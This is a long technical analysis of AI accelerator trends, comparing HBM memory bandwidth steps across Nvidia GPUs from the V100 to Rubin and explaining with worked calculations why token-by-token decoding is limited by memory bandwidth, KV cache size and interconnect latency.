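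The yearly growth rates for the stock are also averages over a period that includes an exceptional surge. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, Epoch, 2026) found that the arithmetic capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew at a rate of roughly 6× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the whole stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. Extending the stock's current rates of 3.3× for arithmetic and 4.1× for bandwidth far into the future would therefore probably overestimate both.

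Epoch's compute-crunch analysis concluded in May 2026 that arithmetic would set the long-run growth of inference capacity because it was growing more slowly than memory bandwidth. Its model did not treat communication between GPUs separately. In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the newer index to Epoch's sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6×. Unlike a comparison of arithmetic and memory bandwidth alone, the newer index includes the gain from connecting more GPUs by fast links.

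## Whether memory bandwidth rises smoothly or in steps

A doubling time is an average over many chips and years. The memory bandwidth of a single product stays the same for as long as it is on sale, and its successor may offer the same amount or more than twice as much. The size of the step depends on three numbers:

memory bandwidth = stacks per chip × pins per stack × speed per pin

A pin is one data connection between a stack of HBM and the processor. An H100 has five stacks with 1,024 pins each, and each pin carries about 5.2 gigabits per second. Together the pins carry about 26,800 gigabits per second, which at eight bits per byte is the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

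### Pins, speed and stacks

An industry standard sets the number of pins per stack. Memory makers and chip designers both build to that standard, so the number changes only when a new standard comes out. The number of stacks depends on the package, the assembly that holds the processor and its memory. The stacks connect along the edge of the processor, which Ma and Patterson call the "shoreline", and the length of that edge limits how many stacks fit. Speed per pin is the easiest of the three to change. Ma and Patterson's table gives the maximum values for each generation of HBM.

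| Generation | Year | Pins per stack | Gigabits per second per pin | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 GB/s |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 GB/s |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 GB/s |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 GB/s |

HBM bandwidth per stack grew 16× in thirteen years, doubling about every 3.3 years. Until HBM4, all of the growth came from faster pins. HBM4 doubled the number of pins but has a lower rated speed per pin than HBM3E, so its bandwidth per stack is only 63% higher.

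Memory bandwidth has risen in larger steps in Nvidia's GPUs than in the memory standard. The bandwidths in the next table come from Nvidia's specifications, and the pin speeds are calculated from them.

| GPU | Year | Stacks | Total pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 4 | 4,096 | 1.8 | 0.9 TB/s |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 5 | 5,120 | 3.2 | 2.0 TB/s |
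| H100 | 2022 | 5 | 5,120 | 5.2 | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 2024 | 6 | 6,144 | 6.3 | 4.8 TB/s |
| B200 | 2024 | 8 | 8,192 | 7.8 | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 2026 | 8 | 16,384 | 9.4 | 19.2 TB/s |

Memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.4 from the B200 to the Rubin because the number of pins doubled and each pin became about 20% faster. The B200 runs its HBM3E well below the maximum speed, while the Rubin runs its HBM4 faster than the 8 gigabits per second in the standard. If both chips had used the maximum values in the first table, bandwidth would have grown by a factor of only 1.63.

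The B200's step in bandwidth came mostly from its package. It has two pieces of silicon joined by a 10 TB/s connection, as Sun notes in a comparison of Nvidia's systems, and together they have enough edge to fit eight memory stacks. Each piece is about the size of an H100 and gets 4 TB/s, which is less than the H200's single piece gets. Some of the rise in per-chip bandwidth therefore comes from bigger chips rather than faster memory.

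Memory bandwidth can stay flat between steps. Nvidia's 2025 B300 has the same 8 TB/s as the B200, according to Nvidia specifications reproduced by the cloud company AceCloud.

### Links and groups

The bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's short-range interconnect, also depends on the number of links and the speed of each. Alpha One Index's *AI Networking & Interconnect Specifications* lists 6 links per GPU for the V100, 12 for the A100 and 18 for the H100, all at 50 GB/s per link. The B200 kept the 18 links and doubled their speed. NVLink bandwidth per GPU therefore rose from 300 GB/s to 600, 900 and then 1,800 GB/s, and the Rubin has raised it to 3,000 GB/s.

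The number of GPUs that share these links changed far more abruptly. Before Blackwell, groups had up to eight GPUs, according to Advanced HPC's *NVLink & NVLink Switch*, which reproduces Nvidia's table. Blackwell's design allows up to 576, and the standard rack has 72. A group's total bandwidth is the number of GPUs multiplied by the bandwidth per GPU.

| GPU | Year | NVLink per GPU | GPUs in a group | Total for the group |
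|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.3 TB/s | 8 | 2.4 TB/s |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.6 TB/s | 8 | 4.8 TB/s |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.9 TB/s | 8 | 7.2 TB/s |
| B200 | 2024 | 1.8 TB/s | 72 | 130 TB/s |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3.0 TB/s | 72 | 216 TB/s |

How much a program gains from the larger NVLink group depends on how many GPUs it needs. A program that fits on eight GPUs gets twice the link bandwidth per GPU on the B200 as on the H100. If a program needs twenty, some of the traffic that used to leave the group over a network at 50 GB/s per GPU now stays on NVLink at 900 GB/s in each direction, an 18× increase for that traffic.

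Nvidia had already described a switch that would extend NVLink beyond one server when it introduced the H100 in 2022, but according to its technical post, the switch was not yet available with H100 systems. The jump in 2024 reflected a change in what customers could buy more than an advance in engineering knowledge.

### Measuring the size of a step

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to help judge how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers express a jump in years. They work out how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate and subtract the time that actually passed. For a quantity that grows exponentially:

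years ahead = doubling time × log₂(new value ÷ old value) − years elapsed

AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years a moderate discontinuity and one of at least a hundred years a large one.

The step from the B200's 8 TB/s to the Rubin's 19.2 TB/s is 1.26 doublings. At Epoch's rate of one doubling every 4.1 years, that is 5.2 years of progress. The Rubin came about two years after the B200, so it was about three years ahead of the trend. To be ten years ahead, it would have needed about 61 TB/s.

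The result depends on which trend is used as the baseline. With every Nvidia flagship since the V100, memory bandwidth has grown faster than Epoch's trend, which doubles every 4.1 years. The table shows the same calculation with other trends and for other specifications.

| B200 to Rubin | Increase | Earlier trend | Doubling time | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | Epoch AI, all accelerators | 4.1 years | 3.2 |
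| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | Ma and Patterson, 2012–2022 | 2.4 years | 1.1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | V100 to B200 | 2.2 years | 0.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | H100 to B200 | 1.6 years | 0.0 |
| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit | 3.9× | Epoch AI, 32-bit | 2.3 years | 2.5 |
| Peak arithmetic, 8-bit | 3.9× | H100 to B200 | 1.7 years | 1.3 |
| Peak arithmetic, 16-bit | 1.8× | V100 to B200 | 1.7 years | −0.6 |
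| NVLink per GPU | 1.7× | P100 to B200 | 2.3 years | −0.3 |

None of these steps is close to ten years ahead of trend. The Rubin's memory bandwidth is exactly on Nvidia's recent trend, because the step from the H100 to the B200 was also 2.4× in two years. A straight line from the V100 to the B200 would put the Rubin nine years ahead, but bandwidth has clearly been growing faster than that, and AI Impacts would treat the growth as exponential.

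Peak arithmetic isn't clearly smoother than memory bandwidth. At 8 bits, the Rubin's step in arithmetic is smaller than its step in memory when measured against Epoch's trends, but larger when measured against Nvidia's recent record. The advertised figures make the step in arithmetic look larger because they compare the Rubin's sparse 50 PFLOP/s with Blackwell's dense 10 PFLOP/s. On that basis, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave the Rubin's inference performance at launch as five times Blackwell's, which would be 3.3 years ahead of Epoch's trend.

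The largest recent step in arithmetic came in 2017, when Nvidia added Tensor Cores to its GPUs. Peak 16-bit arithmetic rose in a single year from about 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 125 trillion on the V100. This put the V100 nearly five years ahead of where growth at Epoch's rate would have been, a larger jump than any memory step in the table. Epoch's 32-bit trend leaves this jump out, which is partly why arithmetic looks smooth in long-run charts.

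The total NVLink bandwidth of a group of GPUs does pass the ten-year mark. It tripled between the V100 and the H100, doubling about every 3.2 years, and then rose 18× with the B200's 72-GPU rack. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken about 13 years instead of two, so the B200 rack was about 11 years ahead of the trend.

This jump should not count for too much. The earlier trend rests on three chips, and AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if it departs clearly from a well-established trend. The size of the jump also depends on where the trend starts. Starting with the DGX-2, a 2018 Nvidia system with 16 V100s, puts the B200 rack about 26 years ahead instead of 11. Finally, the jump is specific to Nvidia. Google was already connecting thousands of TPUs by direct links, so a series for the whole industry might show no jump in 2024.

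AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covered 38 historical trends and found at least one ten-year jump in 20 of them. The researchers picked trends that they thought might contain jumps, so the share among all trends is probably lower. The closest parallel to chip links is telecommunications, where they found no ten-year jump in bandwidth times distance between 1840 and 2015, from telegraph wires to optical fibre. But the delay in sending a short message across the Atlantic, a different measure of the same cables, improved by more than 2,000 years of progress at once with the first telegraph cable in 1858.

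### The revision of Rubin's specifications

The Rubin's 19.2 TB/s is the latest of several figures. Introl, a data-centre company, had put a GPU with eight HBM4 stacks at just over 13 TB/s. Nvidia gave 22 TB/s when it launched the chip in January 2026 and again in its June datasheet, which described all values as preliminary. The cloud company Spheron still found 22 TB/s on Nvidia's product page on 16 August. Nvidia changed the page in September without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reported an official comment from Nvidia on 29 October.

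The table compares the June datasheet with Nvidia's current page. The revised figures for the eight-GPU system come from PCWPlus.

| | June 2026 | Revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | −17% |
| Ordinary network, 72-GPU rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | +13% |
| Memory bandwidth, eight-GPU system | 176 TB/s | 130 TB/s | −26% |
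| Memory capacity, eight-GPU system | 2.3 TB | 2.0 TB | −13% |
| Peak arithmetic per GPU, 8-bit dense | 17.5 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s | none |
| Peak arithmetic per GPU, 4-bit sparse | 50 PFLOP/s | 50 PFLOP/s | none |

The formula for memory bandwidth suggests that the cut came from lower pin speed. Nvidia could hardly have changed the number of pins or stacks a few months before shipping, and each GPU in the 72-GPU rack still has 288 GB. A bandwidth of 22 TB/s requires 10.7 gigabits per second per pin, a third above the HBM4 standard, while 19.2 TB/s requires 9.4. The eight-GPU system lost capacity as well as bandwidth, which would fit GPUs with seven working stacks instead of eight. With seven stacks per GPU, the system would have 2.0 TB of memory and about 134 TB/s of bandwidth, close to the revised figures.

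The revision also changes the size of the step. By Epoch's trend, a Rubin with 22 TB/s would have been four years ahead, while one with 13 TB/s would have been less than a year ahead. The standard had set the number of pins, but the final bandwidth also depended on how fast the pins would run in mass production. A forecaster who used launch figures would have overestimated the step. For NVLink, the cut moved the Rubin from slightly ahead of the NVLink trend to slightly behind it.

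### Rubin Ultra and the supply of memory

Nvidia's next flagship, the Rubin Ultra, may have less memory than Nvidia announced. The original design has four pieces of compute silicon, 16 stacks of HBM4E (a faster version of HBM4) and 1 TB of memory. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 or 256 GB because it might not be able to buy enough HBM. Some of these versions had fewer than 16 stacks, and some used HBM4 instead of HBM4E.

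*Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, September 2026) reports a move from stacks of twelve DRAM chips to stacks of eight. Shorter stacks reduce capacity by a third if the DRAM chips are the same, but they need not reduce bandwidth, because the number of pins does not depend on stack height. Using fewer stacks reduces both capacity and bandwidth.

Sixteen stacks of HBM4 at the Rubin's pin speed would deliver about 38 TB/s, twice the Rubin's bandwidth. Eight would deliver 19.2 TB/s, no more than the Rubin has, on a chip with twice as many compute dies. The reports describe tests, and Nvidia may sell several versions. But they show that a step in bandwidth can depend on how much memory a company can buy, even after its engineers have designed for more.

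### How the installed stock smooths the steps

AI companies run a mix of old and new chips, and production of each new chip takes time to build up. The world's total memory bandwidth therefore rises much more evenly than the bandwidth of the newest chip.

The H200 has about 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100, and customers who switched got the whole increase at once. The average across shipments rose more gradually because H200s replaced H100s over several quarters. Epoch AI estimates that H200s were about 5% of combined H100 and H200 shipments in the second quarter of 2024, 25% in the third, 55% in the fourth and 85% in the first quarter of 2025. The average bandwidth of the chips shipped therefore rose by 8 to 12% a quarter, from about 3.4 TB/s to 3.7, 4.1 and then 4.6 TB/s.

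Some of this smoothness is assumed, because Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to six pieces of public evidence, and such a curve is smooth whatever the true figures were. The 25% is Epoch's reading of a report by the market research firm TrendForce, which said only that the H200's share remained "limited". The change could have been more abrupt than Epoch estimated, but it can't have been instant, because TrendForce also described customers completing existing H100 orders while H200 deliveries began.

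Rubin production has grown faster than that of any earlier Nvidia product. Ian Buck, a vice-president at Nvidia, said on 1 December 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), from the Korean news site iNews24. At 72 GPUs per rack and eight HBM4 stacks per GPU, that is more than 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks a month.

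Those GPUs add about 1.4 million TB/s of memory bandwidth each month. Epoch AI's total for chips shipped by the end of 2025 was 70 million TB/s, so a month of Rubin shipments adds about 2% to that total, and a smaller percentage to today's larger stock. If the stock had kept growing at its earlier rate of 4.1× a year, it would have gained about 9 million TB/s in the first month of 2026. Rubin shipments would have to grow several times over to keep the total on that trend, and even more to push it above.

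The smoothing applies to the world's total and much less to a single buyer. A company that moves a memory-limited model from B200s to Rubins gets up to 2.4 times the speed as soon as the new machines are running. Nvidia and the Japanese company Noetra, for example, are planning a data centre with 27,500 Rubins. That is about twelve days of production at the December rate, too little to noticeably change the world's total, but every GPU there will have 19.2 TB/s from the first day.

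## Why producing text one token at a time is limited by memory

Moving a model from B200s to Rubins gives the full 2.4-fold speed-up only if the chips spend nearly all their time reading memory. They come close to this during decode, the phase in which a model generates its reply. For every new token, the chips read all the weights in use and the whole KV cache, but do only a few operations on each number. The time for a decode step is therefore at least the number of bytes read divided by the memory bandwidth.

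### One step on an H100

A dense model passes every token through all its weights. With 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, the weights take up 70 GB. If the model runs on one H100, the chip's 50 MB on-chip cache can hold less than a thousandth of them, so it has to fetch practically all of them from HBM again for each token. At 3.35 TB/s, this takes 20.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's token takes 140 billion operations, two per weight, which the chip can do in 0.07 milliseconds at its 8-bit peak.

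One user therefore gets at most 48 tokens per second. Doubling the memory bandwidth would raise this limit to 96, but doubling the FLOP/s would not change it.

The arithmetic units are idle for most of each step, so the chip can serve other users at the same time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per step for a batch of users with short conversations, where the KV cache is small enough to ignore:

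time per step = max(weight bytes ÷ bandwidth, 2 × weights × users ÷ peak FLOP/s)

The first term doesn't depend on the number of users, so each user gets 48 tokens per second until the H100 reaches its ridge point at about 300 users, where the total is about 14,000 tokens per second. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone down and the total stays the same.

### What the KV cache adds

The batch of 300 ignores the KV cache, which users don't share.

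The size of the cache depends on the model's attention mechanism, the part that looks up earlier tokens. Attention works through several "heads" in each layer, and each key-value head stores a key and a value for every earlier token. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. By the formula in Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, one token at 8 bits takes up

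2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 byte = 163,840 bytes

A context of 10,000 tokens takes up 1.64 GB per user. (Singh's figures are twice as large because they assume 16 bits.) For a single user this hardly matters, since reading the cache adds only 0.49 milliseconds to a 20.9-millisecond step.

Memory capacity limits the batch size before arithmetic does. The weights fill 70 of the H100's 80 GB, which leaves room for six users' caches. With six users, each step takes 23.8 milliseconds, and the chip produces about 250 tokens per second in total while using 2% of its peak arithmetic throughput.

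More memory capacity would help only up to a point. Each user's token takes 140 billion operations for the weights and 26 billion for attention over 10,000 earlier tokens, or 166 billion in total. As the batch grows, the 70 GB of weights become a negligible share of what the chip reads, and the ratio of computation to memory traffic levels off at 166 billion operations per 1.64 GB of cache, or about 101 FLOP per byte. The H100's ridge point at 8 bits is nearly 600 FLOP per byte, so the chip could reach at most 17% of its peak even with unlimited memory capacity.

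Singh proves a general version of this limit, which is the sum of two parts. In the example, the attention arithmetic contributes 16 FLOP per byte and the arithmetic on the weights contributes 85. The contribution from the weights shrinks as the context gets longer. At 100,000 tokens it is 8.5, and the limit falls to about 25.

The limit is much higher with short contexts. At 1,000 tokens it is 870 FLOP per byte, which is above the ridge point, so an H100 with enough memory could become arithmetic-limited at about 900 users. By the same formula, decode can become arithmetic-limited at contexts below roughly 1,500 tokens, so Singh's conclusion that it is "memory bound everywhere that matters" is slightly too strong.

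The 16 FLOP per byte for attention comes from the model's design. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads, and each group of eight shares one key-value head, so the chip uses each stored number eight times. Without this sharing, the figure would be 2 FLOP per byte and the cache would be eight times as large. DeepSeek-V3 raises the figure further by storing a compressed cache and doing much more arithmetic on it. Erdil calculates that models of this type can become limited by arithmetic at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. The memory limit on long contexts therefore applies to the most common designs and could weaken if developers change them.

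Measurements on GPUs support the analysis for the common designs. *PAPI* (2025) tested OPT-30B, an older Meta model, on Nvidia's A100. With eight tokens per user processed at once, the multiplications by weights became limited by arithmetic above 32 users, but attention remained limited by memory at every batch size up to 128. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that total output stops rising at large batches because attention uses all the memory bandwidth. In *SLIM* (2026), the attention program for Mistral 7B used about 90% of the GPU's memory bandwidth at a batch of 256 but left most of the arithmetic capacity unused.

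On smaller chips, arithmetic can also add to the time per step. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's L4, which has much less arithmetic capacity than an H100, attention arithmetic takes a noticeable amount of time at contexts of 8,192 tokens or more. Dividing the bytes read from memory by the bandwidth then underestimates the time per step, even for a single user.

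### Why reading a prompt is different

Prefill does nearly the same arithmetic as decode but in a different order. If the 70-billion-weight model reads a 10,000-token prompt all at once, it performs about 1.5 quadrillion operations, including attention, which take 0.77 seconds at the H100's peak speed. Reading the weights once takes 0.02 seconds.

If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens for one user, the chip does the same number of operations but has to read the weights 10,000 times. This takes about 211 seconds, more than 270 times as long as processing the prompt. A chip with twice the FLOP/s would nearly halve the time for the prompt but make almost no difference to the time for the reply.

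The difference also affects prices. Erdil estimates that prefill reaches at least 50% of achievable arithmetic speed and short-context decode reaches about 17%, so input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024 had that ratio.

Ma and Patterson argue that the industry has been using the wrong kind of chip for decode. Companies historically built inference systems by scaling down training systems, using fewer or smaller chips. This kept the training chips' balance of arithmetic and memory, which suits prefill well but doesn't suit decode. For this reason, operators often run the two phases on separate servers. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used ten times as many machines for decode as for prefill when serving DeepSeek-V3.

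Ma and Patterson also expect the mismatch to get worse. Of the six trends in language models they examine, five need more memory capacity and bandwidth. These include longer contexts, mixture-of-experts designs and models that reason at length before answering. The exception is diffusion, in which a model drafts all its output at once and then refines it. Diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic.

### Speed for each user and total output

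Sharing one copy of the model across several chips leaves more room for caches. Eight H100s have 640 GB between them, and the weights still take up only 70 GB. The table continues the example with 10,000 tokens of context per user, assuming that the chips read memory at full speed and lose no time communicating.

| Users | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak arithmetic |
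|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 ms | 374 | 374 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 3.1 ms | 322 | 2,580 | 3% |
| 32 | 4.6 ms | 219 | 7,010 | 7% |
| 128 | 10.4 ms | 96 | 12,260 | 13% |
| 347 | 23.8 ms | 42 | 14,560 | 15% |

Going from one user to eight slows each user by only 14% and raises total output almost sevenfold. But each additional user adds a cache to read, and at 43 users the chips spend as much time reading caches as reading weights. Going from 128 users to 347, when memory is full, cuts each user's speed by more than half and raises total output by only 19%.

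Pooling the memory still makes each H100 much more productive. At 347 users, each pooled H100 produces about 1,800 tokens per second, compared with 250 for an H100 working alone, although each user gets the same speed either way. The extra output comes from storing the weights once instead of eight times, which frees memory for caches.

Memory capacity matters much less to an operator who wants high speed. As Erdil points out, an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory once. A service that produces more than about 41 tokens per second for each user cannot read all 80 GB in every step, so a larger memory with the same bandwidth would not help it.

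Operators have to choose a point between the two extremes. In Erdil's full model, which includes communication delays, an 8-bit Llama 3 70B on H100s can generate at most 152 tokens per second for a user. A setup that balances speed against cost generates 99 tokens per second for each of 109 users on seven GPUs.

With long contexts, tokens can't be cheap even if the service is very slow, because the chip has to read each user's cache for every token. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights. At a context of 100,000 tokens, its cache takes up 36 GB per user at 16 bits. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, and a larger batch does not reduce this.

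### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Splitting a model over more chips reduces the time each chip spends reading from memory, but the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer. These messages are small and frequent during decode, so Ma and Patterson argue that link latency matters more than link bandwidth.

Erdil begins with a simple model of this delay. A typical model needs four exchanges per layer, or 320 per token for a model with 80 layers, and a message takes about one microsecond to get from one chip to the next. If engineers cut each weight matrix in both directions, like a grid, an exchange involves only about √N of the N chips and takes 2(√N − 1) hops. For the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, with short contexts, this gives

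time per token = 320 × 1 µs × 2(√N − 1) + 20.9 ms ÷ N

| H100s | Reading weights | Waiting for links | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0 ms | 48 |
| 4 | 5.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 170 |
| 8 | 2.6 ms | 1.2 ms | 264 |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 310 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 208 |

The model is fastest on about 16 chips. With 64, it would be slower than with eight, even if the extra chips were free.

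The number of chips that gives the highest speed follows from setting the derivative of this formula to zero. For large models, the shortest possible time per token is then approximately

3 × (delay of one hop × exchanges per token)^(2/3) × (time to read the weights on one chip)^(1/3)

Reading time is inversely proportional to memory bandwidth, so the maximum speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth. Doubling bandwidth raises the maximum speed by only about 26%.

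The exponent is one third because, at the best number of chips, reading takes about a third of each step and waiting for the links takes the rest. Faster memory shortens only the reading, so a 1% increase in bandwidth gives about a third of a percent more speed. Using fewer chips to reduce the waiting would add almost nothing to this gain, because near the optimum a small change in the number of chips barely affects the total time. By the same reasoning, the exponent for link latency is two thirds, so halving the delay of each hop raises the maximum speed by about 59%.

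Groq's inference chips provide some evidence for the cube root. They keep the weights in SRAM and have up to 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth per chip, about 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Erdil found that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips. This is only one comparison, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

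The evidence on model size is better. According to Epoch AI, which published Erdil's work, the model's other main prediction is that speed falls with the square root of the number of weights. Google had measured minimum times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the 4 milliseconds for the smallest version, a square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

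The cube root applies to the highest speed a single user can get with short contexts and as many chips as the operator likes. At long contexts, the chips spend most of their time reading caches, so total output rises almost in proportion to bandwidth. The Rubin's 2.4-fold increase in bandwidth over the B200 could therefore mean up to 2.4 times as many tokens from a busy server with long conversations, but only about 34% more top speed for one user unless the links' latency also falls.

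### How fast decode could get

Davies and colleagues at Nvidia built a model called LIMINAL to find how fast decode can run on current and future hardware. It describes a chip by its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips synchronise. In the model, the time per token is the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time, plus any delays that the chips can't overlap with other work. The researchers assumed that chips fetch data perfectly in advance and that software adds no overhead, so the results are upper bounds on speed.

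The paper's reference chip has 4 TB/s of HBM3e bandwidth and an 8-bit peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s, each half that of a B200. The simulations covered groups of up to 128 such chips. For Llama 3 405B, a large dense model, with one user and a context of 128,000 tokens, the calculated speed was 80 tokens per second on eight chips, 271 on 32 and 743 on 128. With a context of 4,000 tokens, the calculated speed on 128 chips was 776. The ceiling for this model on HBM3e is therefore about 750 tokens per second per user.

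Waiting for synchronisation accounts for a large part of that limit. LIMINAL assumes three synchronisations in each of the model's 126 layers, at 1.5 microseconds each for large groups. Together they take 0.57 of the roughly 1.3 milliseconds needed per token, so even infinitely fast memory would raise the ceiling only to about 1,760 tokens per second. When the delay was reduced to 0.2 microseconds, doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth gave large gains, but further increases again helped less and less.

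The ceiling is also specific to large dense models. *Serving Intelligence*, a later talk by LIMINAL co-creator Sankaralingam, gave 780 tokens per second for Llama 3 405B on 128 GPUs, but 2,400 for DeepSeek-V3 and 5,000 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The original study put DeepSeek-V3 at about 660. Its equations included the time to read all of this mixture-of-experts model's weights for every token, even the weights that token didn't use. Correcting this probably explains most of the increase.

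Few operators would run at the ceiling, because it would waste so much power. For Llama 3 70B with a short context, Davies and colleagues found that reducing each user's speed by about 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, allows a batch large enough to produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

Real systems also fall well short of the ceiling. Davies and colleagues found that LIMINAL predicted speeds 1.6 to 2.3 times higher than a detailed simulation of a commercial chip did. On a real H100, multiplying a large matrix by a vector took 736 microseconds instead of the predicted 146. They attribute the gap mainly to delays in starting each small program on the GPU and to poor prefetching of data.

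Erdil's full model gives a much lower maximum of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B on 48 H100s. Most of the disagreement comes from the assumed delays. Erdil used figures from Nvidia's communication software, which takes at least 6.8 microseconds per exchange and another 4 to start each program. With four exchanges in each of 126 layers, these delays add up to 5.4 milliseconds per token, almost ten times the waiting time in LIMINAL. Davies and colleagues based LIMINAL's delays on the fastest specialised links that engineers had demonstrated.

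Recent results suggest engineers can remove a good part of the delays that Erdil treated as fixed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report up to 500 tokens per second per user for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, on a single B200 server. The software, TileRT, combines the whole decode step into one GPU program, so the chips don't start a new one for each operation. The model's design must also help. If the server has the usual eight GPUs, reading all 744 GB of 8-bit weights for every token would limit it to 86 tokens per second, so it must read only some of them each time.

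Software can remove the delay of starting programs but not memory latency, the delay of the memory itself. SemiAnalysis notes that GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, while memory latency has not improved. If that continues, new chips will raise a data centre's total output much faster than the speed any one user can get.

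## How reasoning models and reinforcement learning changed the workload

Decode has taken up a growing share of AI computation since late 2024. OpenAI released the first versions of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Both companies used reinforcement learning to train their models to reason. In this method, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed.

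*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) credits o1 with showing that a model keeps improving with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. Researchers call the second effect inference-time scaling. Progress sped up after o1. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Some of that difference must come from better training rather than longer answers.

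Agents apply the same models to longer tasks. A coding agent writes a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes agents that repeat this cycle for hundreds of turns. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in SemiAnalysis that such long sessions now make up most of the traffic on production inference systems.

### Why a long answer costs more than its length suggests

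An answer with ten times as many tokens needs ten times as many decode steps, and the steps get slower as the KV cache grows.

Suppose the prompt has P tokens, the answer has T tokens, and each token takes up c bytes of cache. To write the t-th token of the answer, the chip reads the cache for about P + t tokens. Adding this up over the whole answer gives

total cache reading ≈ c × (P × T + T²/2)

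With a short prompt, the second term dominates, and doubling the length of the answer quadruples the cache reading.

The table applies this to the 70-billion-weight model on eight H100s, with 32 users who each start with a very short prompt. Each token takes up 163,840 bytes of cache, as before. Each read of the weights serves all 32 users, so the table assigns each user 1/32 of it. The times assume the chips read memory at full speed and lose no time communicating.

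| Length of answer | Weights read, per user | Cache read, per user | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2.2 TB | 0.08 TB | 2.7 seconds |
| 10,000 tokens | 22 TB | 8.2 TB | 36 seconds |
| 100,000 tokens | 219 TB | 819 TB | 21 minutes |

The longest answer has 100 times as many tokens as the shortest but takes about 460 times as long. At 1,000 tokens, nearly all the memory reads are for the weights, and these grow only in proportion to the answer's length. At 100,000 tokens, the cache accounts for almost 80% of the reads, and the total grows nearly with the square of the length.

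The arithmetic for attention also grows with the square of the length, but faster arithmetic would not help, because the arithmetic intensity of attention in this model is far below the H100's ridge point.

Ma and Patterson point out that a reasoning model writes many tokens of "thought" before the first token that the user sees. If it writes 10,000 of them, the user in this example waits 36 seconds for the reply to begin.

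The P × T term matters more for agents. An agent with 128,000 tokens of code and earlier results in its context may write only 1,000 tokens in a turn. To generate those 1,000 tokens, the chips read about 21 TB of cache, over 250 times as much as they would after a very short prompt.

### How fast output and spending have grown

According to Epoch AI, the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and so has the estimated worldwide total, which is around 5 billion tokens per second. These counts seem to combine input and output, and they rise both when more people use AI and when answers get longer, so they don't show how much longer the typical answer has become.

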